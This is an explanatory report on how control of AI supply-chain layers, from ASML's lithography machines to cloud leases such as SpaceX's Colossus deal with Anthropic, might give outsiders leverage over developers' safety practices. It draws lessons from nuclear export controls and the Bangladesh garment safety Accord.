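# Which layers of the AI supply chain give outsiders leverage over developers' safety practices

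## How the AI supply chain could give outsiders power over developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They depend on a long chain of other companies that build the machines that make the chips, rent out data centres, generate electricity and run the app stores through which many users arrive. An outsider, meaning anyone other than the developer's own management, might be able to improve a developer's safety practices by controlling something the developer needs. Safety practices are whatever a developer does to limit harm from its models, including testing, safeguards, security against theft, staged release and pausing. In the simplest case, a supplier refuses to provide more until the developer adopts a particular safety measure.

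Elon Musk claimed this kind of power over Anthropic in May 2026. His company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI developer xAI, leased Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). Anthropic badly needed that computing power. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had just said revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80 times a year, when the company had planned for 10. But the press release about the lease did not contain Musk's condition, and it is unclear whether the contract does.

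Leverage is the ability to get a developer to do something by giving, refusing or threatening to refuse what it needs. Conversion is the further step of turning control of an input into a specific safety demand that somebody checks and enforces. An outsider can hurt a developer badly without changing its conduct. It can also change conduct such as where the developer sells or what it charges without affecting its safety testing.

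### From the lithography machine to the customer

Leaving aside minerals, the chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. A chip factory passes each wafer through these machines many times to build up the circuit layer by layer. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest maker of advanced chips. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that data reaches the processor quickly. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. The company that designed the AI chip, usually Nvidia, then sells it under its own name.

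Buyers install tens of thousands of these chips in data centres, which are buildings with heavy cooling and a very large electricity supply. One data centre, Colossus 1, has more than 300 megawatts. Electricity is a separate layer of the supply chain, because the chips can't run without a grid connection or a generator. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own many of the data centres and rent out computing time. Developers also need training data, which includes text, code and images, much of it from the public internet, as well as examples that paid workers write or label. One labelling firm, Scale AI, has served OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026).

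Training produces a model, which is physically a file of numbers (the weights). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Consumers reach a model through a website or an app, and Apple and Google decide which apps their phone stores carry. Businesses and public agencies connect their own software to the model, directly or through a cloud platform. These customers pay for everything above them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observed that they can leave Anthropic at any time, while the company remains bound to pay its own suppliers. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.)

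Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and the result looks more like a network than a chain, with the same firm filling several roles. Amazon and SpaceX both rent computing power to Anthropic, but Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, and SpaceX trains a competing model, Grok. These ties affect what a supplier would lose by refusing to serve a developer over safety, and whether anyone would believe its reason. Either firm would lose rent by refusing Anthropic. Amazon would also damage its own investment, whereas SpaceX would hobble a rival, which would give Anthropic grounds to doubt that safety was the motive.

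### How concentrated the layers are

Economists measure how few firms control a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. High-bandwidth memory has three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. With shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent the sum is

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

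Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. Memory has three firms, but the result is about 2.4 because the leader is so large. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms.

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored most of the layers on this scale, with values as of July 2026. The last column below follows from the scores.

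| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

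Finished AI chips have no full concentration score, but one firm supplies about 86 per cent of them, and that share alone contributes nearly 7,400 points. Further up the supply chain, Chinese plants produce 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal chipmakers need, so gallium has a score of 9,804.

The figures near the bottom of the table are the least reliable. The cloud score uses revenue as a proxy for installed machines. The score for model use comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity there, which is very unlikely to be true of AI use as a whole. Cen and colleagues provide a rough cross-check by counting documented relationships instead of sales. They also find that hardware is the most concentrated part of the network, equivalent to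 about 18 equal-sized firms, compared with 28 for models. The order is the same as in the table, but the gap is much smaller.

A low score does not guarantee that a developer can switch suppliers, because the index measures market shares, not spare capacity. If seven cloud companies have every chip in use, a customer who loses one of them cannot readily switch to another. A chokepoint is a layer with so few suppliers that buyers cannot find an alternative in time, and in a shortage even the cloud may come close to being one. Electricity fits the index worst. Akimitsu gives it no score because the obstacle is the wait for a grid connection, which is about five years for a typical new US power plant.

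Akimitsu also examines what threats a supplier of a scarce input can make. If the input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises that cost by θ per cent. Doubling the price of an input that makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost therefore adds about 0.1 per cent to that cost, too little to make any developer rewrite its testing policy. Withholding the input is a stronger threat because the chip can't be made without it. For many of the most concentrated layers, then, the threat worth studying is refusal to supply.

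### The case for governing through computing power

The standard argument for acting on this part of the chain comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI. They find four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

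Computing power is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a big building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or dataset is easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, for the reasons in the table. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates the first three properties and calls computing power the most prominent lever in both existing laws and proposed treaties.

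Sastry and colleagues define "policymaker" broadly enough to include standards bodies and decision-makers at AI companies, but most of their proposals suit a state, such as compulsory reporting of large training runs, an international register of chips, and physical limits on how many chips can work together. A state can pass laws that bind developers, then use computing power to see who is obeying and stop those who are not. A private supplier or a foreign government can refuse to supply a developer, but it has no law requiring the developer to act differently, and often no way to see whether the developer does.

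Even governments have serious trouble seeing what developers do. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside. A data centre's owner can measure how much electricity a developer uses, but not whether the developer tested its new model for help with biological weapons, or what it did about the results.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. A developer that lost its suppliers would lose most of its income, because serving millions of customers takes enormous capacity, but it would still have the model. Refusing to supply chips is therefore more effective against the development of a new model than against the use of an existing one.

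This leverage may also be weakening. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and that smugglers supply some of those whom the law shuts out. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. Even at the low figure, developers would need only a third as many chips next year to match today's results. Barnett wants governments to secure the option of restraint soon, before it disappears, whereas Chatham House wants controls on several layers at once, so that success doesn't depend on any single one. Neither disputes that shortages hurt developers. Better algorithms also help developers with plenty of chips, so a developer short of them can still fall behind its rivals.

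### Six conditions for turning refusal into a safety demand

Outsiders who control a layer of the AI supply chain can make effective safety demands of developers only if six conditions all hold. The Colossus lease shows how most of them can fail.

1. The developer has no quick substitute. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out, so SpaceX could not shut it down alone.
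2. The outsider has a right to refuse. By October 2026 the two companies had amended their agreements so that neither could give notice before January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.
3. The outsider is willing to bear the cost. SpaceX earns more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported.
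4. The demand is specific. "Actions that harm humanity", the phrase that Euronews (2026) also quoted, sets no threshold and tells Anthropic's engineers nothing about what to do on Monday.
5. The outsider has a way to check. A landlord who sees only power use and network traffic cannot tell a careful safety test from a careless one.
6. The developer prefers to comply. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer facing US chip controls, made its models cheaper to train and run, which served it better than any concession.

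The third condition depends on the market for computing power. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, expected the lease to bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year and thought Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle. That reasoning assumes SpaceX could not find another tenant. When computing power is scarce, a supplier that drops one developer can lease to another within weeks and lose little revenue, while the dropped developer has a harder time finding a new supplier. A cloud supplier's leverage should therefore be greater during a shortage, and a developer that expects to be short of computing power for years has good reason to build its own data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 includes plans to do this. Owning data centres would make Anthropic less dependent on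 cloud suppliers, but it would still need chips and power.

### Delay before effect

When a supplier decides to cut off a developer, the effect depends on how long the developer goes without a substitute after the supply ends. According to an extract from SpaceX's prospectus published by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), either SpaceX or Anthropic could end their agreements on 90 days' notice. Suppose SpaceX gives notice and Anthropic needs six months to find equal capacity. Anthropic then runs short for about three months. If it can find the capacity within the 90 days, it faces only some expense and inconvenience. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

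A cutoff at the top of the chain would take far longer to affect a developer. If ASML stopped selling machines, factories would keep making chips with the machines they have, and the chips already in data centres would keep running. The developer would feel the loss gradually, as rivals with new supplies pulled ahead. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has doubled about every six months. After a year at that pace, a developer limited to its present stock would have a quarter of its rivals' computing power for training.

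A restriction may take effect immediately at the bottom of the supply chain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) records that when a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

The layers with the fewest suppliers thus tend to be the ones where a supplier's refusal to sell takes longest to affect developers. This makes a high concentration index weaker evidence of great power. A slow refusal gives the developer time to stockpile, redesign and lobby, and a change of policy may end it before it takes effect. Chatham House notes that President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's main rule on chip exports in May 2025 and has since relaxed controls on certain chips, while Congress pushed to tighten them.

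### The home government and everyone else

Unlike the other outsiders, a developer's home government can command the developer directly by law, even if it supplies nothing. It can also command suppliers within its reach. Cen and colleagues rank organisations by how far upstream they sit, which puts US federal agencies near the bottom, as buyers. Because the ranking is based on who sells to whom, it leaves out the power to issue orders. The June 2026 suspension came about through such an order.

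Foreign governments control some of the scarcest inputs but risk retaliation if they restrict them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American industry, including lithography systems, wafers and high-bandwidth memory, but advises against using any of these supplies to apply pressure. Those countries rely on American processors, models and cloud services, and Washington could respond even to a joint effort to reduce that dependence by placing conditions on licences for advanced chips. US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so European and Japanese suppliers may need US permission to sell it. China has been more willing to restrict supplies, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

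Private suppliers act through contracts and answer to their investors. Customers can leave, but there are many of them and they would have to agree on what to demand. Courts can order a developer to make changes only if somebody brings a case and a law or contract gives grounds for the order. Campaigners usually don't control any input, so they must work through someone who does.

The home government meets the right-to-refuse condition more easily than any of these, but it may still be unwilling to refuse. Barnett points out that a state which slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, and this fear can restrain a government more than lost rent restrains a landlord.

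### Denial and conditional supply

An outsider that controls an input can withhold it whatever the developer does (denial) or provide it if the developer complies (conditional supply). Denial can slow a developer down, which may be all the outsider wants. But it gives the developer a strong reason to find another source and no reason to improve its safety practices, since no improvement would bring the supply back.

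Conditional supply creates the missing incentive, but it requires the outsider to know much more. A supplier has to know where a chip goes to deny it, but to supply it on condition of proper testing, the supplier has to know what happens inside the developer, month after month. Barnett makes the related point that a government that wants high assurance needs much the same monitoring to steer AI development as to halt it.

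Musk's posts outlined a form of conditional supply. In the version Willison reproduces, SpaceX would rent to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and Musk spent time asking senior Anthropic staff what they did to that end before he was content to sign. These conversations were a check of sorts, made before supply began. Later that month, Musk gave another reason for taking the machines back. In a post quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he wrote that SpaceX might need the computing power itself if it got "super tight". A developer gains little by changing its safety practices to please a supplier who may reclaim the chips anyway.

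## Earlier cases: nuclear supply and garment factories

Other industries have a longer history of attaching conditions to trade. Since the 1970s, countries that sell nuclear reactors and fuel have required buyers to accept international inspection. In the garment industry, buyers set the condition. In 2013, clothing brands that bought from factories in Bangladesh signed a contract obliging them to drop any factory that refused to make its building safe. Both arrangements sometimes failed, and the failures help show which parts of each mattered.

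### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

A nuclear reactor produces plutonium in its fuel as it runs. A chemical process called reprocessing separates the plutonium from the used fuel, and several kilograms are enough for a bomb. A country can therefore buy a reactor for research or electricity and end up with the material for a weapon. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and called it a peaceful explosion. Canada had asked for very little inspection, and *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes the reactor as "virtually unsafeguarded".

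Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them, and the agency's inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site.

The main exporting countries responded to India's nuclear test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, but they disagreed about how much inspection to demand. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, write that in September 1975 Canada wanted "full-scope safeguards", meaning that a buyer would open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including any it had built itself. France wanted suppliers to insist on inspection only for sensitive facilities and technology. The French version left a gap, since a country could train its engineers at an inspected plant and then use their skills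 at an uninspected one. The guidelines the suppliers published in 1978 included a "trigger list" of goods whose sale would prompt a demand for safeguards, but still left out full-scope safeguards.

The US Congress adopted the stricter rule on its own in March 1978. The U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* bars exports of American reactors, nuclear material or sensitive nuclear technology to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities. Congress gave buyers eighteen months before the rule applied to new licence applications. The president can waive it if refusing an export would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or national security, but must send the first such licence for each country to Congress, which has sixty days to object.

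The other suppliers followed fourteen years later, in large part because of Iraq. According to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2000), in which the group's members recount its history, the group was inactive between 1978 and 1991. Iraq, which had accepted inspection by treaty, was then found to have been running a secret weapons programme. It had bought industrial equipment that was not on the trigger list and used it to build items that the list covered.

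In April 1992, 27 supplier countries met in Warsaw (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). They agreed to control "dual-use" goods of the kind Iraq had bought, and they made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), a member should not authorise the export of anything on the trigger list to a country without nuclear weapons unless that country has a safeguards agreement in force covering all the nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. The rule exempts existing contracts and allows rare exceptions for goods essential to the safe running of existing plants.

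A supplier that refuses a sale may lose it to a competitor. To reduce this risk for dual-use goods, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that refuses an export notifies the other members, who consult it before approving the same sale. Each government still makes the final decision on its own licences.

### How inspection made the condition checkable

Under the 1992 rule, suppliers don't have to investigate each buyer themselves. An exporting government mainly has to confirm that the buyer has a full-scope agreement in force, which is easy to find out. The IAEA then checks the buyer on behalf of all suppliers.

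How well the check works depends partly on what the supplier sells. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang 2017) compares two reactor types. American light-water reactors are comparatively easy to monitor, because removing fuel from the core is complicated and inspectors can examine the fuel under water. Operators can refuel Canada's CANDU reactor while it runs, which makes it much harder to account precisely for the plutonium.

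Iraq exposed a more serious weakness, which was that inspectors who look only where a government invites them will miss what it hides. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger system intended to find undeclared work as well. Even perfect inspection only gives warning and does not physically stop anyone. When a South Korean official said in 1975 that a planned reprocessing plant would be open to American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied, in Burr's summary, that the basic worry was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all. A government with a stock of separated plutonium could expel the inspectors and might have a bomb before anyone could respond. The United States and Canada were therefore willing to sell reactors with conditions, but did not want anyone to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant on any terms.

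### South Korea gives up its reprocessing plant

President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. Park needed a reactor that would yield plenty of plutonium and a plant to separate it. Canada was offering to sell the reactor, and France the plant.

In August 1973 a Canadian ambassador asked when South Korea would ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not press the point. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. South Korea had signed in 1968 but had not ratified. India's test hardened Canada's attitude. Jang, who worked from Korean and Canadian archives, dates the ultimatum to 20 January 1975, when Canada announced that it would reconsider the sale if South Korea did not ratify. Three days later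 South Korean ministers recommended giving in. Park approved on 7 March, and the National Assembly ratified the treaty on 19 March.

Jang's dates make it hard to credit American pressure for this, as historians often have. Some of them cite a congressional resolution calling for a delay in reactor loans, but it reached the Senate committee only on 7 March, six weeks after the ministers had made their recommendation.

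Ratification did not stop the weapons programme. On 12 April 1975, less than a month later, South Korea signed a contract for the reprocessing plant with a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. Canada had got the ratification it asked for, but the suppliers now had to make a second demand, that South Korea cancel the plant.

The United States had a loan to bargain with. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a White House staff memo from Lodal and Elliott to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, describes a plan to tell Seoul that the reprocessing plant could jeopardise American financing for its second US-built power reactor. Another declassified paper, published by the National Security Archive, puts the loan at $249 million. South Korea refused in September 1975 and again in October. Its officials said that the plant was for study and that Japan was buying a much larger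 one. When their ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter, American officials replied that a year's uninterrupted operation would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. He conceded that the point was "devastating", but Seoul still did not cancel the plant.

South Korea cancelled the French contract in January 1976, and each of the three suppliers can claim some credit. Canada was now withholding the reactor over the French plant as well. A cable from the US Department of State (1976) reports a meeting on 14 January at which South Korea's deputy prime minister, Nam, expressed concern about the deadline for signing the Canadian agreement, which was twelve days away. Canada might not sign while the French contract was in place. The United States was offering help in return for cancellation. According to The Diplomat's *South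 Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Seoul had been asking since December what nuclear aid it could expect, and Washington was prepared to send staff once South Korea cancelled the French deal.

Choi and Lee give more weight to France's role. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing held back approval of the plant while he sought American help with missiles and a computer for France's own nuclear forces. South Korea learned the reason for the delay from the French company in December and came to realise that it would not get what it had ordered.

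These accounts are compatible. If France had been willing to sell both the plant and the reactors, as Kissinger's advisers feared it might, Canada's refusal would have mattered little. France also gave up fairly little by cooperating. In a cable that Burr summarises, a French official told the Americans that such plants earned little and that Paris would accept a cancellation if the company recovered its costs.

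Kissinger overstated the suppliers' success when he agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", an exchange reported in History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. The suppliers had taken away Park's means of making plutonium, but he still had the fear that had made him want a bomb, and he suspended the weapons programme only in December 1976. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that some of the work continued after that, partly because the United States was planning to withdraw more troops along with its nuclear weapons.

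### Pakistan and the waiver for India

France was negotiating to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant at the same time, and later backed out of that sale too. But Pakistan had started on another route to a bomb, enriching uranium in centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment industry, brought home centrifuge designs and knew which firms made the parts. Pakistani agents then ordered components from companies in Europe and elsewhere. Many of these had ordinary industrial uses and were not yet on any export list, and the controls of 1992 came too late to matter. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. No supplier could offer it much in exchange for giving up its weapons programme, because India, its neighbour and enemy, had already exploded a nuclear device.

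India's case is more awkward for the suppliers, because they abandoned the condition themselves. India never accepted full-scope safeguards, and the 1992 rule shut it out of most of the world's trade in reactors and fuel. In 2005 the United States agreed to resume that trade if India separated its civil facilities from its military ones and opened the civil ones to inspectors. American law barred nuclear exports to India because it had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but Congress voted in 2006 to let the president waive the ban. The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved civil nuclear trade with India in 2008.

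India thus got access to nuclear supplies by accepting partial inspection, while other countries had to accept full inspection. Supporters of the waiver replied that it brought more Indian reactors under safeguards than continued refusal would have, which is probably true. Other governments also learned from it that a big enough country can wait until suppliers give in. The group has been stricter about membership. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it has refused to admit India and Pakistan because neither has joined the treaty.

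### Rana Plaza and the contract that followed

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a nine-storey building near Dhaka that contained several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Western brands had been monitoring their suppliers for two decades through programmes the brands controlled. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour campaigners, objected that this monitoring was secret, gave workers no part in it and committed the brands to nothing. Campaigners had begun negotiating a binding alternative before the collapse. Gap helped write the text, but announced in October 2012 that it would continue with its own monitoring.

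Many brands agreed to terms of this kind within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is dated 13 May, nineteen days after the collapse. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports that the first signatories included 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions.

The contract reached the factories through the brands they supplied, although the factories themselves did not sign it. Each brand had to list its Bangladeshi suppliers and sort them into tiers. The first tier, which had to make up at least 30 per cent of the brand's volume, got inspections, compulsory repairs and safety training. Together, this tier and the brand's other main suppliers had to account for at least 65 per cent. The remaining factories got a first inspection, and compulsory repairs if it found a high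 risk.

The brands did not control the inspections. A committee of three union and three company representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or with what the inspector published unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The factory, its workers' representatives and the brands received each report within two weeks of the visit, and the public received it within six weeks, together with the factory's repair plan.

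If the inspector found a defect, the brand had to require the factory to fix it by a set date and to keep paying its workers for up to six months if it had to close for the work. A factory that refused got a notice, then a warning, and then lost the brand's orders. Every signatory had the same duty, so a factory that supplied five of them and refused to install fire doors could lose all five as customers.

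A brand could also break its commitment by continuing to buy from a dangerous factory. A union could complain to the committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could appeal to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the brand's home country. The Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)* notes that the contract contained no penalty clause, so enforcement against brands depended on arbitration. In 2016, the two global unions brought arbitration cases against two brands over late repairs and the failure to help suppliers pay for them, and both brands settled.

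### Results, and the rival Alliance

By July 2015 the number of brands had risen from 40 to 220. The programme covered about 1,600 factories and, by the International Accord's count, more than 2 million workers.

In July 2013, Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies formed a separate body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 28 members and covered more than 700 factories. The Alliance also described its five-year programme as binding, but no union was a party to it, so no workers' representative could take a member to arbitration for buying from an unsafe factory.

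By the end of 2018, the Accord and the Alliance had both reported that factories had completed more than four-fifths of the repairs their inspectors had called for. The Alliance did no worse on that measure, which counts against the view that the right to arbitration was decisive. But the two results are not independent, because many factories supplied members of both bodies, and a repair that the Accord forced could also appear in the Alliance's figures. The Alliance also started two months after the Accord, and its members knew that campaigners would compare their results with the Accord's. A voluntary scheme might have done less well without a binding one alongside it.

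The two programmes differed more clearly in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. The Accord's brands and unions signed a second agreement, which kept independent inspection and the duty to make repairs affordable, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Companies and trade unions agree on Accord on Fire and Building Safety*. A Bangladeshi body with factory owners among its leaders took over inspections in 2020. The brands remained legally bound after the handover, and the International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* (2021) announced a new binding contract from 1 September 2021. Brands could leave at each renewal, since a contract binds only those who sign it. By January 2024 the International Accord listed 102 brands in its Bangladesh agreement, fewer than half as many as in 2015.

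### Who paid, and who stayed outside

Factory owners complained that foreign brands ordered the repairs and left them to pay. The contract did require brands to negotiate terms that made it financially feasible for a factory to comply. Brands also had to keep their orders with their main suppliers at or above the previous year's level for two years, as long as the business remained viable and the factory met their terms. They paid for the inspections too, up to $500,000 a year each, or $2.5 million over the five years. But each brand could choose how to help, through prices, loans, joint investment or direct payment, and it is much harder to establish whether terms are "financially feasible" than whether a fire door is missing. This made the clause on costs harder to enforce than the clauses on repairs, although the unions did rely on it in their 2016 cases.

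Losing orders can also hurt the workers the condition is meant to protect, because they lose their jobs when a factory loses its customers. The contract required brands only to make "reasonable efforts" to find such workers jobs with safe suppliers. Its drafters presumably expected few factories to reach that point, since there was a long sequence of notices and warnings first, and factories that complied were promised steady orders.

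Customers and suppliers who stay outside an arrangement can undo it. An unsafe factory could look for buyers who had signed no agreement, just as Pakistan looked for firms whose goods no government controlled. The garment unions responded by recruiting more brands. The nuclear suppliers added to their lists of controlled goods and consulted one another about exports they had refused. Neither remedy is complete, but each makes alternative buyers or suppliers slower to find or less profitable to use.

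### Why these demands could be enforced

The nuclear exporters started with more leverage than the brands. Few countries could sell a reactor or a reprocessing plant in the 1970s, so three governments could together close off South Korea's options. Garment factories have many possible customers, so no single brand could have forced them to rebuild. The contract gave scores of brands the same duty to stop buying, which created some of the pressure that the nuclear suppliers could apply because they were so few.

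Both arrangements also made it harder for governments and brands to go back on a refusal. A government that blocks a reactor sale loses an export, and a brand that drops a cheap factory pays more for its shirts, so each will be tempted to make an exception. The 1978 law made the president justify exceptions to Congress, and arbitration gave unions a way to make a brand pay for them. No court or arbitrator enforces the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and its members exempted India once the United States, which had pressed hardest for the rule, wanted to drop it.

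In both cases, the inspectors were independent of the seller and the buyer, and they checked physical things, such as the quantity of plutonium or the strength of a column. South Korea and most of the factories also had more to gain from complying than from refusing, but Pakistan did not. A similar condition on an AI developer would need an inspector whom the developer would admit and a requirement as easy to check as a fire door.

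## Lithography machines and memory

The Dutch company ASML could cut off the supply of EUV lithography machines on its own, whereas it took three governments to close off South Korea's route to a reprocessing plant. If ASML stopped selling the machines, every frontier developer would eventually be affected. Governments have used ASML's position to hold back China's chip industry, but nobody has yet used it to change how a developer tests or secures a model.

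### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

A lithography machine shines light through or off a master pattern and projects a smaller image of it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and "immersion" models sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about fourteen times shorter.

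Light of that wavelength is very hard to make and handle. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors each absorb about 30 per cent of the light that hits them. After ten reflections only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, is left, so the source has to be very bright and the mirrors almost perfectly smooth.

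ASML relies on thousands of suppliers in dozens of countries to build its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). The German firm Zeiss makes the optics, and an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American company Cymer, builds the light source. A competitor would have to reproduce much of this network as well as the machine. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that compete with ASML in older lithography, both worked on EUV and gave up. ASML spent about two decades developing EUV before chipmakers began using it for mass production in 2019.

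China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

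### What a chipmaker needs after delivery

ASML keeps its leverage over customers after the sale because its machines need constant upkeep. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate the machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts, such as the laser in a DUV machine when it wears out. Some experts think China's advanced machines would all stop working within a year if the foreign toolmakers withdrew.

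ChinaTalk doubts that withdrawing service would do damage so quickly. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their field engineers in China, and those engineers would still be there after the companies left, probably on higher pay. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply light sources, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. But ChinaTalk concedes that Chinese firms are much further behind in lithography than in other chipmaking equipment, so losing ASML's machines might stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years. On this account, a supplier can do more damage by withdrawing service than by only stopping sales, but nobody knows how quickly.

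ASML can also monitor its machines remotely. In July 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company's executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might have reached China. According to Casteels, ASML replied that it had never shipped one there and could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. In May 2024 Bloomberg had reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. With these tools ASML can tell where a machine is and whether it is running, but not which AI model the chips it makes will train.

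### Restrictions on China since 2019

The Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, when it withdrew an export licence after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. In 2023 it also began to require licences for the better immersion DUV machines. Casteels notes that the government acted under American pressure in both cases.

The EUV ban has held China back but not stopped it. A DUV machine can print finer details than its wavelength would normally allow if the factory exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, used this method to make a fairly advanced processor for Huawei's phones in 2023. The extra steps take time and spoil more chips. The method also makes immersion DUV machines more valuable to China, which is why American lawmakers now want to restrict them further.

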